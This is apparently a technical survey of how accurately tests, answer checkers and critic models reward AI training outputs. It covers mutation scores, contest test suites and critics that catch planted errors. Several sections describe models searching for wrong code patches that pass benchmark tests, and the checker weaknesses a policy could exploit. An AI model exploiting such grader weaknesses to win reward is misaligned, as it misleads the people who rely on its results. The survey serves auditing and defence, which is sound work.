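The proportions can be far more extreme in real programs. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) cites earlier studies in which only 9–10% of mutants of Java programs and 1% of mutants of C programs contributed anything to the testing. A score over all mutants therefore weights each fault by the number of versions of it that the mutation operators happen to produce. If they produce 40 versions of an easy fault and one of a hard fault, the easy fault counts 40 times as much.

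Counting only the mutants that no harder mutant subsumes removes this inflation, but it still gives each remaining mutant equal weight, however rarely the policy makes that kind of mistake. Identifying the subsumed mutants also requires a record of which tests kill which mutants. This takes more test runs than the plain score, which needs only one failing test per mutant.

### Running cost and how to reduce it

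Running a suite of $T$ tests on $M$ mutants takes up to $T \times M$ test runs. Garg and colleagues needed about 48 hours to run the mutants for a single component in one of their larger systems. The programs that policies write for training tasks are usually much shorter, and the audit runs only once. Running a suite on 96 mutants takes about as many program evaluations as scoring 12 GRPO groups of eight outputs.

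The simplest ways to reduce computation leave the score unchanged. The auditor can stop testing a mutant at its first failed test and skip running any mutant whose altered line the tests never reach, because it will survive. The auditor can also find some duplicates without running any tests, by compiling the mutants and comparing the compiled code.

Other shortcuts only estimate the score. One can run a random sample of the mutants or use fewer mutation operators, although studies cited in *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) found that selecting operators performs poorly once redundant mutants no longer inflate the score. Garg and colleagues trained a model to pick out the mutants that subsume others, which cut test runs by about 90% compared with their baselines. *RM -RF* (2026) uses a model to predict, without running the tests, whether a new test would raise the share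 of mutants killed. Such predictions are useful when a system must score millions of candidate tests, but an audit of the final reward should run the tests because the predictions can be wrong.

### Why line coverage is weaker evidence

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Measuring it takes only one run of the suite, and low coverage is a clear warning, because tests can't detect an error in a line they never reach. High coverage is much less informative. For example, if two tests call min(1, 2) and min(2, 1) but check only that the function returns something, they would run every line and kill none of the three mutants.

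*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training models to write short test suites. Its reward gives no weight to coverage, because a model could otherwise raise its score by writing tests that run the code but check almost nothing.

Tests that compare a program's output with an exact expected answer avoid that weakness, but they can still use the wrong inputs. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a function checks whether rotating a list can sort it, and a mutant skips the rotation that moves only the first item to the end. Given the list [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], the mutant runs its loop and still returns the right answer, because a different rotation sorts the list. The list [2, 1] needs the skipped rotation, so it kills the mutant.

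Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test suites for five Java programs and measured how coverage relates to the number of mutants killed. Suites with higher coverage generally killed more mutants, but largely because they contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was mostly low to moderate. For one program, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero once size was held constant.

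The study measured effectiveness by mutant kills, so it shows that coverage is a poor substitute for a mutation score, but not how well either predicts the detection of real faults. *Using causal inference and Bayesian statistics* (2023) cites an argument that the link between mutation scores and test effectiveness also weakens once the number of tests is held constant. Mutation scores still have a clear logical advantage over coverage, because killing a mutant requires the tests both to reach the change and to detect its effect.

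### Training models to write tests that kill mutants

Many programming tasks have too few tests for a reliable reward, and a language model can write more. Zhu and colleagues used mutation to train such a test writer with GRPO. Their system, MIST-RL, writes tests one at a time and gives test number $t$ the reward

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_{\text{fail}} & \text{if it fails on the correct program} \\ -\rho_t & \text{if it passes but kills no new mutant} \\ \alpha Q_t + \beta \Delta_t & \text{if it passes and kills new mutants} \end{cases}$$

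$R_{\text{fail}}$ is a penalty. $\Delta_t$ counts the mutants that test $t$ kills and no earlier test has killed, with more weight on those in complex code. $Q_t$ measures how specific the test's checks are, and its weight $\alpha$ is only 0.05. The penalty for a redundant test, $\rho_t = 0.5e^{t/10}$, grows from about 0.55 for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth. If three valid tests kill mutants {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3} and {4}, the first is rewarded for three kills, the second is penalised because the first already killed both of its mutants, and the third is rewarded for one kill.

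On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, MIST-RL's tests killed 74.03% of mutants, compared with 45.53% for CodeRM-8B, the test-writing model from which its training started. The paper reports this gain of 28.5 percentage points as a 28.5% improvement. The suites were 19.3% shorter, with 6.14 tests on average instead of 7.61. Removing the focus on new kills lowered the score to 65.1%, and removing the penalty for redundant tests lengthened the suites to 14.2 tests. On two other benchmarks, the gain over CodeRM-8B was about 9 points.

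Zhu and colleagues then used the tests to choose among 10 candidate solutions that a language model wrote for each HumanEval+ problem, picking the one that passed the most generated suites. The pick was correct for 48.78% of problems with MIST-RL's suites, 45.73% with CodeRM-8B's, and about 22.5% with a random choice. A perfect selector would have reached 70.12%. The 3-point gain over CodeRM-8B is five of the 164 problems, and it shrank to two problems with 20 candidates. A large rise in mutation score therefore produced only a small, statistically uncertain improvement in distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones.

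Another weakness is that the tests' pass rate on the correct program was only 74.86%, which matters more when they give a reward than when they are used to choose among candidates. Anyone using them as a reward would first have to filter out the tests that fail on a trusted solution, or many correct programs would fail.

Huang and colleagues retrained MIST-RL on a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, and also ran its tests on wrong programs that people had submitted to coding contests. The tests rejected 11.6% of these programs before training and 32.4% after it, so training on mutants helped the tests catch errors that no mutation operator had made. However, the share of valid tests, meaning those that the correct program passes, also rose from 13.8% to 64.1%, so much of the gain may have come from learning to write valid tests. *Ockhamareto* caught 44.6% of the wrong programs with a slightly lower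 share of valid tests, 61.5%, which suggests that choosing better inputs matters too.

Mutation operators produce a narrow range of faults, so *TestSmith* adds faults written by a language model. These include logic errors, boundary mistakes, type errors and unhandled cases. The reward penalises tests that fail on correct code. Training starts with single functions with changed operators, then moves to single functions with model-written faults, and finally to tasks that span several files. On 500 problems kept out of training, the mutation score rose from 74.99% to 100%. The success rate within five attempts rose from 56.50% to 74.19%.

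The wider range of faults is a sensible improvement. *Knowledge-Guided Synthetic Bug Feedback for LLM-Based Unit Test Generation* (2026) likewise found that a model wrote tests that caught more real bugs when its feedback came from faults modelled on real bugs rather than from ordinary mutants. But once a suite scores 100%, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a better one. The score also covers only the faults that *TestSmith*'s generators produced, so a policy's wrong algorithms could still pass.

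Neither MIST-RL nor *TestSmith* used its tests as the reward for training a policy to write code, so their mutation scores are evidence about the tests alone. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, did train a model to write code using generated tests as the reward, but with natural errors instead of mutants. They rewarded a test writer for exposing faults in a second model's programs, and trained the second model to pass the tests. According to their project page, the second model became as good as one trained on trusted tests.

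## How well do tests and answer checkers reject the wrong answers models write?

Mutants are all close to a correct solution, so a mutation score leaves out programs built on a wrong idea. To include them, an auditor can collect outputs that people or models wrote, use an oracle to determine which are correct, and run the signal on all of them. The share of wrong outputs that the signal rejects is its detection rate on *natural errors*, meaning errors that nobody made on purpose.

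*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that observations made during training are in general not enough to detect or identify the wrong outputs that a checker accepts, so training logs cannot replace the oracle.

### Contest programs with known verdicts

Programming contests are a convenient source of labelled programs because the contest websites have already judged every submission with their own tests. But the websites rarely publish those tests, so most of the tests in CodeContests, a widely used training set, come from randomly altering the few inputs that were available.

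Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, made new tests for the same problems and compared the two sets. They sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem and kept the 10,166 problems that had at least 10 of each. This gave them 1.72 million submissions to run.

On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs, but also at least 90% of the correct ones. A policy training on these problems would almost never get a reward. One cause was invalid tests, as only 67.1% of the old generated tests met the problem's limits on its inputs. The other was that many problems have several right answers, and the old tests accepted only one.

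For the new tests, one language model wrote programs that generate inputs, and another wrote programs that check whether the inputs are valid. A third model wrote a checker for each problem to recognise alternative answers. With these tests and checkers, nearly twice as many problems met a given minimum on both rates.

Wang and colleagues report how the rates vary across problems, without an overall average. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, calculated averages for several suites on 2,000 of the problems, after removing invalid tests. These are the results for the 1,000 problems that need no special checker:

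| Test suite | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 99.0% | 76.3% | 0.75 |
| HardTests | 98.3% | 79.3% | 0.78 |
| TACO | 96.5% | 83.7% | 0.80 |
| CodeContests+ | 96.0% | 85.7% | 0.82 |
| CodeContests++ | 95.9% | 96.3% | 0.92 |

To build CodeContests++, Shi and colleagues looked for programs that the contest website had rejected but the existing tests accepted. A language model studied each program, ran it on small inputs to locate the fault, and wrote an input to make it fail. Adding these inputs to CodeContests+ cut the share of wrong programs that pass from about 14% to about 4%. If the evaluation included the programs these inputs targeted, the 96.3% rejection rate overstates how well the suite would catch new wrong programs.

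The contest websites' verdicts can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues argue that some of the accepted programs their tests reject contain real bugs that the official tests missed.

Wrong programs can also be rejected because of invalid tests. On the 1,000 problems that need a special checker, removing invalid tests from CodeContests+ lowered its detection rate from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs had failed only on those tests.

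### The detection rate depends on who wrote the errors

The programs in these two studies came from human contestants, whose mistakes may differ from a model's. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, tested programs written by both humans and models. They built HardTests, a set of 26,600 contest problems whose tests include large inputs and inputs meant to break careless or slow solutions. For each of 1,253 problems, they sampled 10 programs from each of three models. To get the true verdicts, they submitted the programs to the contest website Codeforces or ran the official tests of another site, AtCoder. Submitting programs to a website is far too slow for training but works for an audit.

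He and colleagues report *precision*, the share of accepted programs that are correct. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, precision was 79% with HardTests and 61% with TACO, an older training set whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. For programs written by people, precision was slightly higher with TACO, at 81% against 79%. He and colleagues attribute this difference between model and human programs to slow programs. About 30% of the models' wrong programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 15% of the human ones, and HardTests has more of the large inputs that expose them.

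This fits Shi and colleagues' table, where TACO rejects more of the contestants' wrong programs than HardTests does. Someone who compared the two test suites only on human-written programs could therefore pick the one that is worse for training a small model.

The strength of the model matters too. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, sampled eight programs per problem from three models and measured the share of wrong programs that each set of tests rejected:

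| Tests | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests only | 65% | 48% | 29% |
| CodeContests, generated tests | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| Klear-CodeTest | 91% | 88% | 84% |

DeepSeek-R1 is the strongest of the three models, and every set of tests caught a smaller share of its errors than of the other two models' errors. This is probably because a stronger model avoids the obvious mistakes, so the ones it still makes are harder to catch. A detection rate measured on a weak model's errors may therefore be too high for a strong model.

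Overall, Klear-CodeTest rejected 87.8% of wrong programs and accepted 91.4% of correct ones, but these figures depend on a weak check of correctness. Fu and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the available tests, including their own. They therefore counted wrong programs that passed every test as correct, which inflates the 87.8%. The 91.4% is inconsistent with their definition, under which Klear-CodeTest should accept every correct program. The decline from the weakest model to the strongest is better evidence, because the same rule applied to all three models.

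### Why precision depends on how often the policy is right

Suppose a test suite rejects 90% of wrong programs and accepts 95% of correct ones, and the policy gets 10% of its programs right. Out of 1,000 programs, 100 are correct, and 95 of those pass. The other 900 are wrong, and 90 of those pass. So 95 of the 185 accepted programs, or 51%, are correct.

In general, if $p$ is the share of programs that are correct, $a$ the share of correct programs that the tests accept and $D$ their detection rate, then

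$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + (1-D)(1-p)}$$

With the same tests, precision is 90% if the policy is right half of the time, and 9% if it is right 1% of the time. In data from He and colleagues, the precision of the TACO tests also rose with the stronger models, from 61% on programs by the 7B model to 70% on those by the 14B model from the same family and 88% on those by GPT-4o. On the hardest problems, precision for the 7B model was only 18% with the TACO tests and 56% with HardTests.

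Precision can rise with a stronger model even while the tests catch a smaller share of its errors. Precision measures how much of what training reinforces at a given moment is correct, but it is a poor way to compare test suites unless they are run on the same programs.

He and colleagues also state that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, another training set, are wrong, although their main experiments measure other test suites. This figure alone isn't enough to calculate the detection rate, which also depends on how often the policy is right. If the tests accept 95% of correct programs, the detection rate is 84% for a policy that is right 10% of the time and 39% for one that is right 30% of the time.

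### Searching for wrong patches that pass

A sample of ordinary outputs may not include any that exploit a weakness in the test or answer checker, even if a policy could later learn to exploit it. The alternative is to search for wrong outputs that pass.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix reported issues in real software projects. Each task comes with tests and a reference fix. The audit had three steps:

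1. A language model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.
2. The benchmark's own tests ran on these patches.
3. Each patch that passed went through a comparison with the reference fix. Patches with the same text dropped out at once. For the rest, a script called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and checked whether the results differed from those of the reference.

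A task counted as affected if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference. Rajan also recorded a stricter measure, which counts a task only if the results differ on a case described in the issue. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Searching model | Affected tasks, out of 49 | Affected on a case stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
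| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were identical in all three rows, so the percentages depend on the searching model as much as on the tests. Even the 57.8% figure understates the weaknesses, because 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) were affected in at least one of the three runs. But a policy in training would not be given part of the reference fix, so 32.0% is the more realistic figure for this model. A patch can also differ from the reference and still be valid, which is a reason to look at the stricter column. The tasks came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

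Comparing the patches that passed with the reference fix removed some false alarms. Without this comparison, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks the only patches that passed were the real fix. Although the searching model was asked for a wrong patch, it sometimes wrote the reference fix, and it did so much more often when it could not see the reference. In that case, 28 of the 91 patches that passed had the same text as the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 when the model could see it.

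Rajan also tried R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks built for training coding models. Between 2 and 4 of its 16 usable tasks were affected. The exact number is unknown because the audit kept only excerpts of the patches for two of the tasks.

A model can write extra tests to catch the wrong patches, but when Rajan tried this, 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. Adding them to the reward would have traded false acceptances for false rejections. Asking another model whether the new tests worked did not help much. Of 61 claims that a test blocked a wrong patch, 30 were false when Rajan ran the test on both the patch and the reference. Running every new test on both takes little compute by comparison, and it shows whether the test rejects that patch and accepts the reference.

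A task counts as affected in these percentages if its tests accept a single wrong patch, even if they would reject many others, so none of the percentages is a false acceptance rate.

### Answer checkers for mathematics

Checkers that compare a final answer with an answer key rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one written in an unexpected form.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on models' answers to problems from four mathematical training sets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest of the four sets. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40%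 of correct answers.

The false rejection rate was also higher for stronger models, because they solve more of the difficult problems, whose answers tend to be complicated expressions that simple rules fail to match. As with test suites, a rate measured on a weak model can be too optimistic for a strong one.

A precision of 99% does not guarantee a high detection rate, because precision also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a checker with this precision accepts 86% of correct answers. If the model is right 80% of the time, the checker accepts about 7 of every 200 wrong answers, a detection rate of 96.5%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the checker accepts about 8 of every 50 wrong answers, a detection rate of only 84%. Cai and colleagues' figures, as Gupta and Joshi report them, are better evidence. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted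 no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a J of 0.90.

The share of *rejected* answers that are correct depends on how often the model is right, as well as on the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. That is compatible with a false rejection rate of 14%. A checker that rejects every wrong answer and 14% of correct ones would produce about that share if the model were right 82% of the time.

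Language models used as checkers recognise many correct answers in unusual forms that rules miss, but they also accept more wrong answers. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, a model-based checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.50. Huang and colleagues used a model only to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. The share of correct answers accepted rose by about 3 percentage points, and precision stayed above 98%.

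Those figures come from samples of ordinary answers, which would hardly ever contain odd patterns such as garbled text. When Huang and colleagues built answers from such patterns, the answers easily fooled every model-based checker they tested that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Generated test cases for checkers

Fuzzing, the automatic generation of test inputs, also works for answer checkers. It needs no oracle if the method used to generate an answer determines whether that answer is correct.

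Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, started from 4,990 reference answers and edited them. Some edits kept the meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently, and a correct checker should accept the results. It should reject answers whose meaning was changed, for example by adding one to a number. Four checker configurations gave 307,420 verdicts in total.

Configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent answers in the formats they were supposed to handle. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on almost half of the answers. Easily fixed problems with spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the library's default configuration. Difficult mathematics seldom caused failures.

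These percentages do not predict how many correct answers a policy would lose, because a policy may produce the various forms in very different proportions. At least half of the equivalent answers Xin gave each configuration tested only spaces and punctuation.

Three of the configurations rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth allowed an error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected all such answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more. Its average false acceptance rate for off-by-one answers was 16% because 16% of the reference answers in the test were at least 10,000. On a training set, the rate would be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on the share of reference answers that large.

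Xin also separates wrong verdicts from missing ones. The configuration with the loose tolerance gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers, because it crashed or could not read them, and it judged all the others correctly. If the training code gives no reward when there is no verdict, a missing verdict counts as a false rejection when the answer is equivalent and looks like a detection when the answer is wrong.

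Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, reports an extreme case of this. A standard tool for validating structured data failed to read any of 80 faulty commands, so it accepted none of them and appeared to have a perfect detection rate. Ray runs each generated answer through both the checker under test and a stricter one, then inspects the cases that only the first accepts. Most of the experiments used checkers with deliberate bugs, so the high false acceptance rates (83% in mathematics, for example) demonstrate the method and do not describe checkers in use.

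In a small trial of real software, the mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All 10 contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer in the way Ray required. Whether these answers are errors depends on what the training is meant to teach.

### What samples, search and mutation each find

Rajan's audit used all three approaches, so it allows some direct comparisons. For natural errors, it examined patches that had been used to train a coding model. The model's developers had kept each patch because it passed the tests. Of the 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result from it on a case described in the issue. Most of the differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. Reviews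 by other models gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. For similar data from R2E-Gym, the figure was 5.4%. No person checked these labels.

On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, the audit's brief search found wrong patches that passed on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Among 1,344 passing patches by five of the benchmark's leading models, Rajan's reviewers confirmed only 12 as wrong (0.9%), though their rules were strict enough to miss some. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first is a share of tasks and the second a share of patches. The search identified tasks that needed better tests, although the sample showed that those weaknesses had so far let through few wrong patches from leading models. Neither result shows how often a policy would write such patches after being rewarded for them.

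In Terminal-Bench-Science, mutating reference results exposed weaknesses in the graders that a model's search had missed. The benchmark's tasks ask for scientific results, such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps, and a grading program checks whether they are accurate enough. A model was given an hour per task to get a wrong result accepted, and it failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then made 780 mutated versions of the reference results for 40 tasks, for example by rescaling them or adding noise. The graders for five tasks accepted clearly wrong results, four of them because they allowed larger errors than the task did.

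The search had covered four of those five tasks without finding the problem. The searching model looked for ways to avoid the work, whereas these graders could pass a policy that did the work but got a somewhat inaccurate result. A policy could make that kind of error without trying to exploit the grader.

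## How is a critic's ability to find planted errors measured?

Tests need code to run, and answer checkers need an answer key. Research papers, proofs and long arguments often come with neither, so a training signal for them may have to start with a critic. Evaluators usually measure a critic by planting errors, because they then know what the critic should find.

The evaluator makes two copies of each output believed to be sound, then adds a single flaw to one and records where the flaw is and why it is wrong. The other copy stays unedited as a control. The critic reviews both copies with no hint of which is which. A review of the flawed copy counts as a hit only if it identifies the planted flaw, and a complaint about the control counts as a false alarm.

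### Recall, precision and false alarms

A critic's *recall*, or detection rate, is the share of planted flaws it names. Its *precision* is the share of its complaints that are right. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of clean outputs it complains about. For a critic that writes many comments, the average number of false complaints per clean output is more informative than the false alarm rate.

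Recall alone cannot expose a critic that complains about everything. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, show how much it can hide. A backtest tries out a trading strategy on past market data, and it is worthless if, for example, the strategy uses prices from the future. The benchmark has 48 flawed backtests, each with a clean control that differs in one detail of method. These are the results for backtests written as code:

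| Model | Flaws found, out of 48 | Clean controls flagged, out of 48 | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 42 | 0 | 100% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48 | 8 | 86% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 38 | 56% | 0.21 |

Three of the models had perfect recall, but GPT-4o mini also flagged 79% of the clean backtests. Most of the false alarms were about a legitimate safeguard, such as a line that sets realistic trading costs.

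As with test suites, precision depends on the share of items that are flawed. If 10% of the backtests were flawed instead of half, GPT-4.1 mini's precision would fall from 86% to 40%.

The prompt affects how many flaws a critic finds and how many controls it flags as much as the model does. With no list of possible flaws in the prompt, DeepSeek found 35 of the 48 flaws and flagged 45 of the 48 controls. With a list of the eight types of flaw, it found all 48 flaws and flagged 10 controls. The results in the table come from a third prompt, which added that clean backtests were common. An evaluator should therefore measure a critic with the prompt that training will use.

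### CriticGPT

The best-known study of this kind is OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, a code critic that McAleese and colleagues trained from a GPT-4 model. Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, who reported a median of five years' Python experience, added bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. Their bugs were noticeably subtler when they were asked for ones that the critic sometimes missed.

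For a human baseline, contractors from the same pool reviewed the altered code. They could run it and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Other contractors rated each review from 1 to 7 on whether it had caught the planted bug. They could see a description of the bug but not who had written the review.

ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, and CriticGPT caught more still. The paper shows the three shares only in a bar chart, without exact figures. McAleese and colleagues attribute the humans' lower share mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The human reviewers represent the people who were producing OpenAI's training data, not the best reviewers available.

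A separate test used naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. The main result is that contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, with ties counted as half. The paper's abstract gives 63% for the comparison with people, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives 63% for the comparison with ChatGPT.

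The overall preference also reflects brevity, style and the number of petty complaints, so neither figure is a detection rate. People had already caught the natural bugs, so this test gives little evidence about bugs that people overlook.

Both models invented problems much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT. When contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, the results were more thorough than the reviews they wrote unaided and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own.

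McAleese and colleagues also built a search procedure that makes CriticGPT more or less talkative without retraining it. The procedure forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the two that a reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. From the 28 candidate reviews, it then picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages quoted}$$

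A higher $\lambda$ favours longer reviews, and so recall over precision. The tested settings averaged between two and five quoted passages per review. The best setting for training is not known, because finding it would require collecting a separate set of ratings and training a policy for each setting.

### Results on papers and on natural errors

Later studies moved from short pieces of code to whole documents. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in research papers from eight fields. The best system, which ran GPT-5.5 over a paper passage by passage, caught 71.6% of the errors. It found 85% of the flaws in experiments but only 47% of small edits to formulas. Six models run through the same system together caught 83.3%, so other models caught some of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed.

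A commercial reviewer in the same study caught only 26.5%, but it makes just a few high-priority comments per paper. Low recall may therefore mean that a critic left out flaws it had noticed, though those flaws are no more useful for training than ones it missed.

The checker in *To Err Is Human* caught 60% of 90 errors planted in AI papers. The models in *RPCBench* caught about half of the faulty premises and rarely objected to sound ones, so they objected too little, whereas GPT-4o mini objected too much.

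*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) found the same two failings together on natural errors. Its benchmark, ReaLMistake, has 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, which experts labelled as right or wrong. The tasks were writing mathematics problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence and spotting questions that have no valid answer.

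The study tested 12 models, all of which are now old. When they checked GPT-4's fact-checking, a newer version of GPT-4 had a precision of 95% but caught only 12% of the wrong responses. Llama 2 70B caught 83%, but its precision was only 62.4%. Flagging responses at random would have done as well, since 62.9% of them were wrong. Human experts, tested on a smaller sample, reached 95.5% on both measures.

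Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's newer code reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding model. These bugs had been reported by an earlier AI reviewer and confirmed by people, so the test leaves out any that both reviewers missed. Still, as with test suites, a rate measured on human code may overstate the share of bugs a reviewer would catch in a model's code during training.

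### An audit of judges of mathematical reasoning

Some critics end their review with a verdict, and only the verdict counts. For example, CoT-Pass@k, a measure of mathematical ability, credits a solution only if its final answer is correct and a judge model approves the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested whether such judges notice bad reasoning.

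They took 720 solutions with correct answers, written by two small Qwen models for problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four edited versions of each, for 3,600 items including the unedited controls. Each judge read every item three times, and an item passed if more of the verdicts approved it than rejected it. R1-distill is the judge that CoT-Pass@k specifies, and the other two are larger. The table gives the share of items that failed:

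| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| One number changed in the middle, answer still correct | 7% | 2% | 8% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer still correct | 15% | 8% | 13% |
| Only the final answer changed | 82% | 66% | 29% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 75% | 46% | 38% |

The judges rejected solutions with one number changed in the middle about as often as they rejected the originals, so J is roughly zero. Even the deletions, which left a visible gap before the answer, raised the rejection rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

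The last two rows suggest that the larger judges rely on mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer. Changing the answer everywhere damages the reasoning more than changing it once at the end, but it also makes the reasoning agree with the wrong answer. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 caught fewer errors when the reasoning and answer agreed. R1-distill caught more, so this explanation does not fit all three judges.

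Whether an edit leaves the final answer correct matters because a simple answer checker can already catch wrong answers. The judge is needed for solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and in CoT-Pass@k those are the only errors it can affect. V4-Flash's detection rate averages 45% over the four edits, but nearly all of that comes from edits that make the answer wrong. For the two edits that leave the answer correct, the average is 11%, compared with a false rejection rate of 7%.

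Nobody checked by hand whether each changed number affected later steps. A judge could reasonably excuse an error with no consequences, so the audit may understate how well these judges detect serious gaps in an argument.

### From criticism to reward

The direct way to turn a critic's review into a reward is to give 1 if the critic finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one, or to subtract points for each flaw. If any complaint sets the reward to 0, every false alarm on a correct output becomes a false rejection. A complaint that misses the real flaw still lowers a flawed output's score, so more flawed outputs can lose reward than the critic's recall suggests.

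Trębacz and colleagues argue that over-sensitivity is acceptable in a check used for training, but that a reviewer people use must avoid false alarms or they will stop reading it. I think this is right only up to a point, because a critic like GPT-4o mini in the backtest study would withhold the reward from four in five sound outputs, leaving little difference in reward between good and bad work. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a policy trained too hard against such a check may become overly cautious or stilted.

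A critic can name a flaw without lowering the score. The judges in the mathematics audit first list any issues and then give a separate yes or no, so a judge can describe an error and still approve the solution. Checking whether the score falls requires a separate test, which is the usual approach for reward models.

The indirect route goes through a human rater who reads the criticism. Let $r$ be the critic's recall, $a$ the chance that the rater lowers the score when the critic has named the flaw, and $u$ the chance that the rater lowers it for that flaw without such help. The detection rate of the resulting reward is

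$$D = r\,a + (1-r)\,u$$

With a recall of 80%, $a$ = 70% and $u$ = 20%, the detection rate is 60%. Suppose another critic has a recall of 90%, but makes so many false complaints that raters act on only half of its valid ones. The detection rate then drops to 47%, even though recall is higher.

The CriticGPT study did not measure $a$, but contractors often deleted some of the critic's comments, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about problems the critic invented. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs for a hard contest problem was correct, without running either. An early critic didn't help significantly, mostly because it couldn't find the bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, and noted that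 consistent biases in the critic could undermine this assumption.

### Three ways to get the wrong number

Outputs assumed to be clean often contain flaws. In *To Err Is Human*, the checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers, and human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 complaints they checked (83%). In the CriticGPT study, contractors rechecked answers that a first rater had called flawless but the critic had faulted. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating.

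Controls can contain real flaws, so counting every complaint about a control as a false alarm penalises good critics. If a fifth of the controls have a real flaw and the critic finds 60% of those, it will appear to have a 12% false alarm rate even if all its complaints are correct. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues don't report precision on their planted errors. An expert can correct for this by checking the complaints about the controls, which takes a lot of work but much less than searching every control for flaws. The planted errors need checking too. When Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of theirs, 33 were clearly errors, five were ambiguous and two were not errors.

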